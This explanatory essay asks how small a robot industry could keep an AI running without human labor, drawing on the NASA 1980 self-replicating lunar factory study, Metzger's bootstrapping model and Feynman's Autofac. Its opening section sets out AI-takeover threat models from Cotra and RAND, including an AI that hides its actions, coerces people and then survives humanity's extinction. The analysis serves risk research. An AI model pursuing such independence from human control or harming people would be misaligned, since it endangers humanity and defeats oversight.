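# How small a robot industry could sustain an AI without human labor

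## What it means for machines to supply themselves

Artificial intelligence needs chips to compute and power plants to run the chips. People mine the ore for this equipment, build it and replace whatever fails. If robots took over all of that work, an AI could in principle keep running without people. It is an open question how small the robots' industry could be, and proposed answers range from a handful of scavenging robots to most of the world economy.

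The question comes up in research on AI risk because an AI that lost its human workforce before it had a replacement would stop running. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, points out that people run the power plants that supply the grid and manufacture spares for the countless parts that break. Graphics processors, the chips on which most large AI models run, last about five to seven years by the group's figure. Their replacements come from a supply chain scattered across the world, and much of the know-how is in engineers' heads. An AI that killed everyone while it still depended on them would probably destroy itself. AI Impacts grants that a very capable AI might work out how to do every job on its own, but it would be risking its survival on skills it had never tried, and practicing them, for instance by running a chip factory, would be hard to hide.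 The argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals, since one without them might kill everyone anyway.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed the term "self-sufficient AI population" for AI that no longer depends on human labor. She defined it as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, industry and robots that sustain them, such that if every human suddenly died "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely", meaning until they approached hard physical limits. The robots and industry must already be in place. An AI capable of running power plants might not meet the definition if people still did the physical work there, because it might have no robots to replace them on the day they died. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not reach this milestone within ten years. She chose it partly because AIs that wiped out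 humanity before reaching it would also cause their own end. Even before then, AIs might seize control while still relying on people for key physical tasks, or coerce people into building what they lacked.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, arrived at a similar condition by studying whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer and two colleagues began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it with scenarios involving nuclear war, engineered pathogens and climate change. Vermeer's account, Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), rules out nuclear war as too weak but considers the other two possible, though immensely hard. The AI would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, control over the physical systems that create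 the threat, the ability to win human help and hide its actions, and the ability to carry on without people. The Sociable, a technology news site, gives RAND's wording of the last as the ability to "survive and operate without human maintainers". Some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to keep acting after society, including its own suppliers, had begun to collapse. This condition is less demanding than Cotra's, because a large enough stock of spares might carry an AI through a campaign of some years, but not indefinitely.

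### A machine in a sea of parts

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to work seriously on how a machine could reproduce. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) describes his earliest model, the kinematic machine. The report came from a 1980 summer study that included plans for a self-copying factory on the Moon. Von Neumann's machine has an arm and a memory tape, and it moves about in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up a part, checks it against the instructions on the tape, and throws it back if it is the wrong one. When it finds the right part, it searches for the next and joins the two. It continues until it has built a second body, then copies its own tape into the new machine and switches it on.

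Von Neumann's machine uses the instructions on its tape in two ways. It follows them to build the body, then copies them without interpreting them, much as living cells do with DNA. This avoids a problem described in *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* (2017), a review that applies the idea of the self-replicating factory to cells. If the machine needed a separate set of instructions for copying its instructions, those would need copying too, and so on without end.

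The logic of self-copying therefore holds up, but it assumes a supply of sophisticated parts. A machine that finds motors and sensors floating past doesn't need a mine, a smelter or a machine shop. The NASA team gave an absurd extreme of this, a row of industrial robots that are each complete except for one fuse. The first robot takes a fuse from a conveyor belt, plugs it into its neighbor, and has "reproduced", though nearly all the complexity was already in the unfinished neighbor. At the other extreme, the team imagined a machine that could build its twin out of a hot gas of mixed isotopes. All real cases, including people, fall in between. By NASA's estimate, describing a 100-kilogram human body atom by atom would take about 10^28 bits, while the chromosomes hold only about 10^10, and a rich and orderly environment supplies the rest.

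Knowing that a machine can copy itself is therefore of little use without knowing what it starts from. The NASA team described stages of increasing difficulty: copying from finished parts and subassemblies, then from feedstock such as metal bars and sheets, then from raw materials. Each stage requires new machines, which the system must also copy. A robot that receives metal bars needs machine tools to cut them, and those tools have parts of their own.

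Even at the simplest level of self-supply, using more types of part makes the system larger. *Mechanical Self-replication* (2024) describes a paper design, a recent descendant of the kinematic machine, that builds with 19 types of block. Each extra type requires more recycling machines and a larger sorter. At roughly 120 blocks per machine, the design needs at least 2,280 blocks. With *n* types, the number of blocks grows in proportion to *n*, and the length of the instructions in proportion to *n* log *n*. A power plant or a chip factory has far more than 19 types of part.

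### Closure

Engineers use "closure" to mean the degree to which a system can make everything it needs to reproduce itself. A system with full closure needs no outside supply. For parts, this means the factory can make every part it is made of.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) cites the example of Ford's River Rouge complex, which the company began building outside Detroit in 1918. The plant took in iron ore, limestone, lumber and coal, made its own iron, steel, glass and engines, moved them on 100 miles of internal railroad, and turned out finished cars. It came close to full closure for cars, but the relevant test here is whether it could have built another plant like itself, which is much more complex than a car.

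It would have to pass that test in matter, energy and information. Matter closure means being able to handle materials in every way the job demands, so the plant would have to make furnace linings, stamping presses and locomotives as well as fenders. Energy closure means having enough power in the right forms: coal for the furnaces, electricity for the motors, and a surplus of both for construction. Information closure means control of the whole process. At the Rouge, this came from managers, drawings and a large workforce, and some of what the workers knew was never written down.

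In each of these, the plant could fall short in kind, amount or speed. For the railroad, qualitative closure means the plant can make a steel rail at all. Quantitative closure means it can make 100 miles of rail and still have steel left for the presses. Throughput closure means it can make the rail fast enough, which for a plant with no outside supplier means before the old track wears out. The NASA team turned these requirements into a design procedure. If the system cannot make an item, or cannot make enough of it, the designer adds a machine. If the system is too slow, the designer allows more time or changes the machine. Each new machine may create new gaps, so the designer repeats the process, then makes a final pass to remove excess capacity.

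Nothing guarantees that this process stops. The NASA team gave a condition for it. Suppose that making each part on the list requires, on average, *r* new parts that were not on the list before. If the same ratio holds at every round, a list of *N* parts grows to

*N*(1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = *N* / (1 − *r*),

which is finite only when *r* is less than 1. The total is very sensitive to *r*. A list of 1,000 parts ends at 2,000 if *r* is 0.5, and at 10,000 if *r* is 0.9. Much of the disagreement over the size of a robot industry comes down to how quickly new machines begin to reuse parts and processes that the system already has.

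The process probably stops somewhere, because machines share many common elements, such as shafts, motors and wiring, one operation can produce several kinds of part, and one machine can perform several operations. Industry as a whole also reproduces itself. Freitas and Merkle treat the factories of the United States as an existence proof, since together they can make more factories. This sets a very large upper limit on how large a closed system needs to be. According to the NASA report, the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown".

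The existence proof does not show that machines can supply themselves without human labor, because American factories have people in them. Freitas and Merkle answer that an economy which makes all its own structure counts as self-replicating whether humans or computers control it. That convention is reasonable for engineers planning a lunar base with operators on Earth, but it doesn't work under Cotra's definition, because people supply the economy's labor and control. Their evidence that machines can reach full information closure is even weaker. They cite computer viruses, which copy themselves unaided but run on computers that people built and plugged in. Like von Neumann's machine in its sea of parts, a virus depends on components it did not make.

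A system that falls short of full closure can still make nearly all of itself and import the rest. Engineers call the imported items vitamin parts, by analogy with the vitamin C that humans must eat because their bodies cannot make it. Typical examples are microchips and ball bearings, which are light, hard to make, and cheap to ship. An AI without people would have no one to ship them, so the system would eventually run out of these parts and stop.

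A fully closed industry still takes in ore and sunlight from outside. It counts as closed because it digs the ore and collects the sunlight itself. Some critics have objected that a sealed box with no incoming energy or material could not keep building copies of its contents without breaking the laws of thermodynamics, but this does not apply to an industry that takes in both. Ford's Rouge plant could take in iron ore from Ford's own mines and still be closed, provided that it could also make the ships and the mining equipment. The boundary is harder to draw on an Earth that people have left. Robots could gather motors from an abandoned warehouse much as they would gather ore, so the warehouse is also a local resource. But it would not be restocked, so it could only delay the need for closure.

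### Running, replacing and growing

Arguments about self-sufficient machines often fail to distinguish three tasks that make different demands on industry: keeping existing machines running, replacing those beyond repair, and increasing their number.

Running is the easiest. NASA defines repair as any operation that leaves a system's population, designed mass and complexity unchanged, including swapping out worn components. With a stock of spares and robots able to fit them, a system could do this for years without making anything. Eventually the spares run out, the chips fail, and the repair robots wear out. From then on, replacement requires the system to manufacture whole machines, including the machines that do the manufacturing. A population that holds steady indefinitely therefore needs full closure, just as a growing one does.

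Growth requires faster production, so an industry that can replace its worn-out machines may still build too slowly to expand at a given rate. For example, an industry with 100 machines that each last ten years, with ages evenly spread, must produce ten machines a year to maintain its numbers. To double every five years, it must produce about 25 in the first year and more each year after that.

Cotra's essay separates similar stages for AI: avoiding a shutdown, making more copies, and sustaining growth across many orders of magnitude, which would require new sources of energy and materials and, in time, new science. Software makes the first two stages harder to separate, because AIs could fit more copies onto their existing chips by making smaller or more efficient versions of themselves. For a while, the number of AIs might rise even as the stock of hardware fell. Cotra expects such gains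 to run out, after which more copies would require more mines, chip factories and power sources.

### Seeds, bases and the meaning of "small"

A self-supplying industry has at least two sizes. The seed is the equipment it starts with, and the closed base is the smallest industry that has reached full closure. The seed's size is a poor guide to the size of the closed base, since a seed can be far too small to copy itself.

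Gitik (2018), in *Optimal Seeding and Self-Reproduction from a Mathematical Point of View*, formalizes part of this for a finite set of machines, *M*, that can reproduce itself from available resources. A seed is any subset of *M* that can manufacture the whole of *M*, perhaps in several steps. *M* is always a seed of itself and may be the only one. Gitik finds the seeds with a graph that has a point for every subset of *M* and an arrow from one subset to another wherever the first can build the second. Every subset with a path of arrows leading to *M* is a seed. Each arrow is labeled with the money, energy or time that step requires, and the path with the lowest total identifies the best seed. The result depends on which of these is measured, so the quickest seed to grow need not be the cheapest.

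The machines in a seed may be very different from those in the finished industry. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, modeled a lunar industry whose first imported machines build cruder ones, which then improve over several generations. About 12 metric tons of equipment land on the Moon over some 20 years, and the industry has a mass of 156 tons when it reaches full closure. The first figure therefore understates the size of a self-sufficient industry by a factor of 13. It also excludes the help of people on Earth, who in the early stages operate the robots by remote control, supply the technical knowledge and send the electronics. An AI that had lost its human workforce would have to get all of that elsewhere.

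Tons are the usual measure in the space literature, where launch costs dominate. Discussions of AI more often count robots or people. In their debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee consider how many humans a given population of AIs would still need, and whether those humans would need expertise or could follow the AI's directions.

These measures do not convert into one another. The small version of the lunar model by Metzger and colleagues has 156 tons of equipment and 60 humanoid robots, or 2.6 tons per robot. A version with faster manufacturing reaches as much as 40,000 tons and 100,000 robots, or 0.4 tons per robot. Since the ratio changes more than sixfold within one model, a fixed ratio is unlikely to hold across models. A count of robots also leaves out the furnaces and chip factories they tend, and it depends on how much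 one robot can do. The count of people measures how far an industry is from self-sufficiency, so it is zero for every self-sufficient industry, whether that industry weighs 100 tons or a billion. None of the three figures means much without the size of the AI population the industry must support, since a base that can renew its own control computers may be far from able to renew a large data center.

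People have proposed four answers to how small a self-supplying industry could be. The NASA study proposed a factory of about 100 tons, designed to copy itself from lunar soil. Metzger and colleagues would start with a much smaller, crude and incomplete industry and let it grow until it could make everything. Others think a few robots with a capable AI could sustain themselves with the solar panels, chips and machinery that humans left behind, and rebuild an industry from there. Lee thinks an AI would need most of a modern economy, including mines, factories and repair crews across the world, before it could do without people.

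## A factory designed to copy itself: the 1980 NASA study

A factory that only has to copy itself can be much simpler than ordinary industry, which must supply whatever customers want, from medicines to jet engines. The factory needs to make only its own parts, and its designers choose what those are. If a part is hard to make, they can look for a machine that works without it. This freedom is the best reason to think that a complete robot industry could be small.

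Bradley (1980), in *First Attempt To Define A Self-Replicating System*, found a near example of such a system in the Sprout-Waldron Company of Muncy, a remote town in central Pennsylvania. The company built farm and paper-making machinery. It had a foundry, a woodworking shop, a drafting office and a toolroom that kept its lathes and milling machines in repair. Bradley thought that the factory, with people to run it, could duplicate everything except possibly the foundry. A shop would need only a tiny fraction of its abilities to make all its own parts, since a lathe that can turn thousands of different shafts needs to turn only the few used in its own shop. Bradley even imagined a shop with one universal machine for turning, milling and drilling, plus a small furnace and grinder for its cutting tools.

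Mobile robots, which Bradley called "factons", would then replace the machinists. The shop could make most of a facton, but it would need computer chips, steel bars, abrasives and a power supply from outside. A machine shop can be this small only because it sits at the end of a long supply chain. The NASA team tried to fit the rest of that chain, from mining to chip-making, into a single factory.

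### Ten weeks in Santa Clara

The idea reached NASA's leadership at a workshop in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in June 1979. Freitas and Merkle's account is partly firsthand, since Robert Freitas later worked on the design. One working group's test case was making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with a 100-ton payload. An ordinary factory of that size would need 6,000 years, while one that first multiplied itself would need less than 20.

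In September 1979 NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, presented the idea to the Commonwealth Club of San Francisco. He said that 100 tons of machinery on the Moon, after reproducing for 20 years, could make 20 billion pounds of aluminum a year. He believed that "the technology is presently available" and that development would take a decade or so.

NASA then made advanced automation the subject of its 1980 summer study, which brought 65 scientists, engineers and NASA staff to the University of Santa Clara for ten weeks. The organizers informally decided to avoid fully self-replicating systems, which they considered too controversial. Frosch arrived in the third week and insisted that somebody work on them. Four participants, Rodger Cliff, Freitas, Richard Laing and Georg von Tiesenhausen, left the space manufacturing team and formed their own, with about seven weeks remaining.

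The four recommended that NASA start with a robot arm that assembles a copy of itself from supplied parts. The copy would then have to show that it could do the same by building another, which they called the Fertility Test. Later stages would work back from supplied parts to raw materials. Frosch left when the administration changed in 1981, and the new leadership did not fund the work. Von Tiesenhausen submitted a proposal for a further study, apparently without result. In 1983 Frosch wrote to Freitas that he knew of no one working seriously on the subject. The numbers in the design therefore come from one summer's work, without the follow-up the four had wanted.

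### Copying whole factories or growing one

The team described two factory designs. The first, which it called unit replication, came from a NASA memorandum that von Tiesenhausen and Darbro (1980) finished just as the summer study began. In it, a factory builds complete copies of itself. One section mines raw material and refines it into bars, sheets and castings, and a second turns these into parts. The parts go either to a production hall, which makes goods for people, or to a "universal constructor", which makes new factories. The constructor has a fixed station, which holds the master computer, and mobile units that carry parts to the new site and assemble them there. Storage depots between the sections keep the factory running when a section breaks down. Once the copy is complete, the parent factory transfers its control programs to it.

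Each factory makes three copies and then switches to producing goods. *Feasibility*, the engineering part of the team's 1982 report, gives two schedules. If every factory builds its three copies at the same time, there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 factories after three generations. If each factory builds them one at a time, there are 326 after nine rounds.

This first design is large. It might need gigawatts of power, so the team ruled out a nuclear plant as too heavy and too hard to copy. They instead assumed a solar power station covering tens of square kilometers. Each factory would make the solar panels its copies needed.

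The 100-ton figure comes from Freitas's design, called unit growth, in which a seed lands on the Moon, unfolds into a factory 120 meters across and expands outward to a planned full size. The factory is a disk, which keeps internal transport distances short. It can also build new seeds and send them elsewhere, for example when local ore runs out. As the summer went on, the team noticed that the two designs were converging, since both needed materials processing, fabrication and assembly. However, the power estimates remained far apart. The growing factory needs 1.7 megawatts, several hundred times less than a gigawatt.

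### From lunar soil to machines

Freitas and Zachary (1981), who presented the growth design at a conference, describe how the seed would set itself up. Robots emerge from the landing pod, erect a small temporary solar array and place three radio beacons, the minimum the robots need to determine their positions. Mining robots level the ground. Five paving robots then melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. When part of the floor is ready, other robots move the main computer to its center and begin to put up the solar roof and the production machinery. All this takes one year of actual operation.

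The mining robots are modified front loaders. They dig a ring-shaped pit around the factory, deliver the soil to hoppers at its edge, and carry the waste back to fill the inner side of the pit. The factory later expands over the filled ground.

The soil then goes to the chemical plant, the largest and least certain part of the design. The plant has 13 components. One separates minerals with an electric field, and the most complex treats them with hydrofluoric acid. The acid converts the metals in the minerals to fluorides, which the plant separates and reduces to pure metal with sodium. Other components extract gases, phosphorus and boron, or make other acids.

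The team estimated the size of this chemical plant from earlier designs for space factories rather than by adding up its equipment, as the appendix *LMF Chemical Processing Sector* explains (LMF stands for Lunar Manufacturing Facility). The factory was to process 40 tons of soil for each ton of finished machinery, so making 100 tons a year required 4,000 tons of soil, or 0.13 kilograms a second. The earlier designs needed between 140 and 600 tons of plant for every kilogram of soil processed per second. This gives a chemical plant of 18 to 78 tons, close to the 15 to 76 tons in the team's summary. The earlier plants also drew between 25 and 140 watts per kilogram of their own mass. Combining the lowest mass and power figures gives about 0.5 megawatts, and combining the highest gives about 11 megawatts. The team thought the lower values more likely, because processes that use liquids need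 less energy than those that roast dry rock.

The fabrication section turns the refined materials into parts. By the team's count, industry uses about 300 fundamentally different ways of making parts, and the factory would need only four of them:

- plaster casting, for most shaped parts
- vapor deposition, for thin aluminum sheet and the wire cut from it
- extrusion, for basalt fibers that serve as insulation
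- laser machining, for the roughly one part in ten that needs further cutting or finishing

The appendix *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* tests whether one casting robot could make all the parts for a 100-ton factory in a working year. At an average of 0.1 kilograms each, that is a million parts. The team assumed about a thousand different kinds, so the robot could keep a sample of each as a pattern, with a total weight of only 100 kilograms. Each batch of molds yields about 100 parts, so the robot would need to complete 10,000 batches in the year, or one every 52 minutes, which leaves about 30 seconds to mold each part. The team thought this feasible because most parts would be simple or have a pattern in stock, but the calculation allows no time for breakdowns.

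Finished parts go to an automated warehouse. Assembly robots join them into subassemblies and inspect the results. Mobile robots then install the subassemblies at the edge of the growing factory or use them for repairs. A central computer directs smaller computers in each section. It draws 37 kilowatts, far less than the data centers that run large AI models. The team considered leaving some or all of the control to people on Earth. Freitas and Merkle note that the design aimed at full closure in materials, parts and energy, though not necessarily in information.

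The solar canopy, a roof of solar cells on thin posts, covers the whole factory. According to *LMF Solar Canopy Power Supply*, the cells deliver about 150 watts per square meter, so the required 1.7 megawatts takes roughly 11,300 square meters, the area of a circle 120 meters across. The panels would weigh 13.6 tons if they were as light as those in designs for orbiting power stations. The team allowed 22 tons to include transformers and cabling.

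The factory has no solid walls because the Moon has no weather to keep out, and vapor deposition can use the Moon's natural vacuum. On Earth, the same factory would need a building and vacuum pumps, but it would have air and water, which the lunar version must extract from soil.

The estimates for a seed able to make 100 tons of its own components in a working year are:

| Part of the seed | Mass (tons) | Power (kilowatts) |
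|---|---|---|
| Radio beacons | 1.0 | not given |
| Paving robots | 12.0 | up to 10 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 | up to 10 |
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 | 380–11,000 |
| Fabrication, without electronics | 0.1–20.0 | 0.3–345 |
| Assembly robots | 0.1–1.2 | 0.1–20 |
| Warehouse | 1.0 | 10 |
| Transport vehicles | 1.0 | 6 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4.0 | 40 |
| Central computer | 2.2 | 37 |
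| Solar canopy | 22.0 | none |
| **Total** | **63.1–145.6** | **470–11,500** |
| **Nominal value** | **100** | **1,700** |

The nominal 100 tons falls well within the range, and the team concluded that it had at least tentatively shown the design to be feasible. But the low total leaves out the chip-making equipment, which the summary table lists in brackets at 3 tons and the fabrication appendix puts at 7 tons. The table's treatment of the canopy is a bigger problem.

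The canopy weighs 22 tons at both ends of the range, although the power demand differs by a factor of 24. At the same weight per kilowatt, a canopy that supplied 11.5 megawatts would weigh about 150 tons, more than the entire nominal factory. Scaling the canopy to the demand widens the range for the seed's total weight from 63–146 tons to about 47–272 tons. A 100-ton seed is therefore plausible only if the chemical plant's power use is near the low end of the estimates.

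### Where the 100 tons came from

The 100-ton figure predates the design. The Woods Hole group had used it in 1979, and so had Frosch in San Francisco. Freitas and Merkle write that the team "assumed" it, and the report gives several reasons for the choice. NASA could plausibly deliver 100 tons to the Moon, since four Apollo missions could land very roughly that much. A definite weight would also make an unfamiliar idea easier to picture than a list of proportions would. Neither reason concerns how small a self-copying factory could be.

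If every machine in the factory shrinks to half its mass and does half the work, the factory makes half as much each year, but a copy of it also weighs half as much, so the copying time stays the same. In principle, the designers could keep shrinking the factory until some machine stopped working in proportion to its size. They would then have to redesign the whole system.

The team believed that many subsystems were approaching this limit at 100 tons, but it worked through only one example, the acid plant. The space scientist David Criswell had told the team that such a plant scales down almost in proportion until it weighs about 1 ton. The design has two acid plants of 1.25 tons each, one in each half of the factory. By the same proportions, a factory with two 1-ton plants would weigh 80 tons, and one with a single 1-ton plant would weigh 40. The example therefore shows that a factory cannot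 shrink indefinitely, but not that 100 tons is the minimum. The 1-ton limit is itself an extrapolation from a plant that weighed about 823 tons.

Finally, the team compared its figure with earlier estimates. Freitas had argued for a 433-ton seed aboard an interstellar probe, a much harder mission than a lunar factory. Work by the Space Studies Institute at Princeton had produced estimates of 15 to 107 tons for several types of lunar factory. The institute held workshops in 1978 and 1979 on building solar power satellites with manufacturing plants that could partly reproduce themselves, according to *Space Solar Power Review*. The team chose 100 tons as an "intermediate trial value".

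The low estimates are poor evidence for a fully closed factory, because the plants they describe would still import some parts. The 433-ton seed is a closer comparison. In the same paper, Freitas described a system that could extract 84 chemical elements and would take 500 years to copy itself. The 1980 team brought the copying time down to one year largely by designing machines that need only 18 elements. The team chose one year as a trial value, for much the same reasons it chose 100 tons.

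### Growth on paper

With both trial values in place, the growth calculation is simple. The seed spends its first working year setting up. Then each 100 tons of factory makes another 100 tons a year, so the total doubles annually. The time *T* needed to reach *N* units is

*T* = 1 + log₂ *N*,

which gives 2⁹ = 512 units after ten working years. If the factory then switched from copying itself to making goods, it could turn out 51,200 tons a year. (The text of the report gives the output as 100 log₂ *N*, an evident slip, since its table multiplies 100 tons by *N*.)

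The team also worked out a faster case, in which all the existing units join in building the next one. One unit needs a year to build a copy, two need half a year, and *N* units need 1/*N* of a year, so

*T* = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*.

For large *N*, this sum is close to the natural logarithm of *N* plus 0.58. The factory therefore grows by a factor of about 2.7 each year instead of doubling, and after ten working years it has about 12,400 units that together produce 1.2 million tons a year.

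| Working years | Calendar years | Units, doubling | Output (tons a year) | Units, fast case | Output (tons a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 200 | 4 | 400 |
| 5 | 10 | 16 | 1,600 | 83 | 8,300 |
| 10 | 20 | 512 | 51,200 | 12,367 | 1.24 million |
| 18 | 36 | 131,072 | 13.1 million | 36.9 million | 3.69 billion |

Each working year takes two calendar years because the factory runs on sunlight and stands idle through the lunar night, which lasts about two weeks. The team listed several ways to power the factory at night, including batteries, flywheels, nuclear plants and power beamed from orbit, but did not explore them in depth. A factory with continuous power would complete ten working years of growth in ten calendar years instead of twenty.

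The report claims that after 18 years the factory could match the industrial output of all humanity, which the team estimated at about 4 billion tons a year. This assumes the fast case and counts only working years, so it would take 36 calendar years on the Moon. Simple doubling over the same period gives about 1/280 of that output. Reaching Frosch's 20 billion pounds a year, or about 9 million metric tons, would take 24 calendar years in the fast case and 34 to 36 with simple doubling.

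The fast case also overstates growth, even under its own assumptions, because its formula starts with the year in which the original unit builds the first copy and leaves no time for setup. Adding the setup year that the doubling case includes would reduce the total after ten working years from about 12,400 units to 4,550.

The assumption of perfect cooperation is harder to defend. At 12,367 units, the system would have to complete another 100 tons of factory every 43 minutes, which is less time than one casting batch takes. That is possible only if the units work on many copies at once and every new machine is useful as soon as it is in place. But a new chemical plant produces nothing until its pipes, power and computer are all working, so the fast case is best read as an upper limit.

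Both cases also assume that the factory puts all its output into growth and loses nothing to wear. Space could also limit growth. Two participants in the summer study, Vidya Taneja and Peter Walsh, calculated that units packed on flat ground can keep doubling only for as many generations as each unit has sides. After that, units in the middle have no room to build, and growth continues only around the edge. The team answered that a connected factory could keep its interior supplied and rearrange itself, so growth would not have to slow so early. The final limit is the Moon's surface, which about 3 billion seeds would cover.

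### What the team did not show

The team presented the seed as a "proof of principle" and called the numbers for its components "only crude estimates". The largest gap is the lack of a complete parts list. A rigorous demonstration would have to list every type and size of part in the factory, with the number of each, and show that the fabrication section could make them all within a year. The team estimated that this would take tens of thousands of hours of work even for the simplest system. The entire summer study, which also covered other subjects, took about 10,000 hours.

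Instead of making the list, the team argued that if the four fabrication processes can make the kinds of part that most machines share, such as bolts, springs and pipes, they can probably make the factory. This is a reasonable first check, but it could easily miss a single part that stops the whole system. For example, the team suggested that the laser could cut its own mirrors, and found enough carbon dioxide, nitrogen and helium in the soil to fill it, but could not yet say whether the factory could make and assemble all of the laser's other parts.

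A finished design would have shown that 100 tons is enough for a closed industry, setting an upper limit on the smallest possible size. The NASA design lacks the parts list needed to show this. It doesn't set a lower limit either, because the team never tried to find the smallest factory that would work.

The team thought the missing automation for fabrication and assembly could be ready in 10 to 20 years, given enough money and staff. It was more cautious about size. It wrote that the minimum size "remains unknown" only a few pages after the table of masses for the 100-ton seed, and in *Realization*, its proposal for a research program, it described the systems studied so far as "quite large".

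## Starting smaller: later designs and the machines built so far

The NASA team designed its 100-ton seed to start expanding itself with material from lunar soil as soon as it had set itself up. Some later designs start with much less, from 12 tons of equipment down to a 50-kilogram box, because the seed only has to build the next set of machines or because someone keeps sending it the parts it cannot make. These designs depend on far more outside help than their weights suggest.

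### A seed that cannot copy itself

Metzger and colleagues, whose lunar model first appeared online in 2012, wanted to reduce the weight that rockets would have to carry to the Moon. Importing chips from Earth was the obvious choice at first, because making them on the Moon would require heavy, specialized equipment. But a growing industry needs more and more chips. In the model, if Earth has to supply them indefinitely, the weight of the shipments grows exponentially, and within a few decades they cost too much to launch, so the industry eventually has to make its own.

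Their solution was to send modern equipment that cannot copy itself and use it to build cruder machines. The first set consists of five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots for assembly and repair, and a power station. It weighs about 7.7 tons and draws 64 kilowatts. Each hour it takes in 20 kilograms of soil and makes 4 kilograms of parts.

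These parts are poor, because the refinery can produce only crude mixed alloys. The machines have to be thicker to make up for it, so second-generation equipment weighs 2.5 times as much as the imported equipment it replaces. The factor falls to 1.5 in the third generation and to 1 from the fourth. Metzger and colleagues compare this to starting with machines of the 1700s and working forward to the 2000s, with the advantage that people on Earth already know how everything works. Meanwhile, the industry makes a growing share of its own electronics:

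| Generation | Control of the robots | Materials | Electronics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Remote control, or people at a lunar outpost | Gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells | Imported inside complete machines |
| 2.0 | Remote control | The same, in larger amounts | Imported as finished units |
| 2.5 | Remote control | Plastics, rubber and some chemicals added | Crude components made locally, finished units imported |
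| 3.0 | Remote control, with trials of autonomy | More chemicals, simple fabrics | 90% local, chips imported |
| 4.0 | Closely supervised autonomy | Layered and other advanced materials | 95% local; work begins on chip-making machines |
| 5.0 | Loosely supervised autonomy | Large-scale production | 99% local, including chips |
| 6.0 | Nearly full autonomy | Everything needed | 100% local |

In the faster version of the model, which grows to as much as 40,000 tons, the printers run at full speed and the industry needs 41 tons landed from Earth. In the slower version, which ends at 156 tons, the printers average half that speed. There are fewer new machines to fit with imported electronics in the early years, so 12 tons from Earth is enough.

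The slower version levels off near 100 tons for several generations before it reaches full closure. Metzger and colleagues suggest this might be significant because it matches the NASA team's figure. But the match is weak evidence, since the NASA team picked 100 tons as a trial value, and the plateau appears in the newer model only because Metzger and colleagues slowed production to save on launches.

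A more useful number is the 72 tons of equipment and robots that the lunar industry sends to start a second industry in the asteroid belt, six times what the Moon received from Earth in the slower version. In its fifth generation, the lunar industry sets aside material for six spacecraft to carry this seed. The 72 tons is also an assumption, but a colony too far from Earth for remote control would plausibly need a more complete set of machines.

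The model is sensitive to several other assumptions. It assumes the equipment runs 70% of the time, which is possible only on sunlit peaks near the lunar poles. Closer to the equator the figure would be 40%, and the industry would end up less than a tenth as large. If the robots took three times as long to assemble each machine, the project would need either about 83 tons landed from Earth or another six to eight years.

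Printing speed matters most. Metzger and colleagues assume in their model that each printer makes up to half a kilogram of parts an hour, while commercial printers at the time made 0.10 to 0.15. At those speeds, one generation might need ten years to build the next. Adding printers helps only up to a point, since the industry has to copy the printers too. A 300-kilogram printer that runs 70% of the time and makes 0.1 kilograms an hour while running needs almost six months to print its own weight. (The paper gives three months, but 300 kilograms at an average of 0.07 kilograms an hour takes about 4,300 hours.) Metzger and colleagues therefore suggest using the printers to make molds and casting most parts in metal, which brings the design closer to the NASA factory.

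The electronics are the largest uncertainty. Metzger and colleagues chose the percentages in the table as targets and did not derive them from a design for a chip factory. They set aside 80 tons of construction equipment and 10 tons of metal for dust-free buildings to house the chip-making machines. It is unclear whether the machines themselves would fit into a 156-ton industry.

The model also leaves out the cost of developing the equipment and of operating it from Earth. The operation matters more for an AI without people, because human operators steer the robots through the first three generations, and more operators are needed as the industry grows. They work in a simulation that hides the 2.5-second signal delay. Earth also keeps sending cameras, computers, motors and sensors for the robots after the lunar industry has begun to make their frames. An AI could steer the robots and supply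 the designs, but the computers it runs on would then be part of the industry, and the 156 tons does not include them.

### A machine shop in a box

A seed that only does metalwork can be even smaller. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, Carl Feynman (2024) proposed the "Autofac", a metal shed one meter on each side that weighs about 50 kilograms. A two-armed robot 30 centimeters tall works inside it with a lathe, a milling machine, a grinder, an oven for hardening steel, and tools for drawing wire, winding motors and making ball bearings. An AI in a data center controls the robot over WiFi and asks people for help when it gets stuck.

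To copy itself, the Autofac takes in a 60-kilogram package of steel castings, electronics and other supplies. It builds a second shed against its own back door and then fills it with tools. The remaining 10 kilograms or so come out as scrap and used lubricant.

Feynman estimated the copying time from a full-size machine shop. He took the price of all its machines, subtracted the cost of the steel, and treated the rest as a machinist's wages. This gave about a year for one machinist to build another shop, and a professional machinist he asked thought this was about right.

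The Autofac's tools are one-fifth of normal size, which speeds up the work. At the same cutting speed, such a tool makes a cut one-fifth as wide and one-fifth as deep, so it removes 1/25 as much metal per second. But the machine it is making contains only 1/125 as much metal, so the job takes a fifth of the time. Feynman then divides by four because the robot never rests, and doubles the result because it is clumsier than a person:

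1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 year,

or about five weeks. If every copy also copies itself, there are about a thousand Autofacs after one year and a billion after three.

The estimate could easily be too low. Electric motors and ovens do not shrink as well as lathes, and Feynman concedes that real factories may build machine tools with highly productive equipment that the Autofac lacks.

The Autofac is also far from self-sufficient. Feynman describes the entire economy as the smallest technological system that can reproduce itself, and the Autofac is a machine for turning some of that economy's simpler products into a copy of itself. By weight, its supplies are 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else, including copper wire, abrasives and all the electronics. These shares are rough because Feynman scaled them down from the whole American economy and did not add up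 a parts list.

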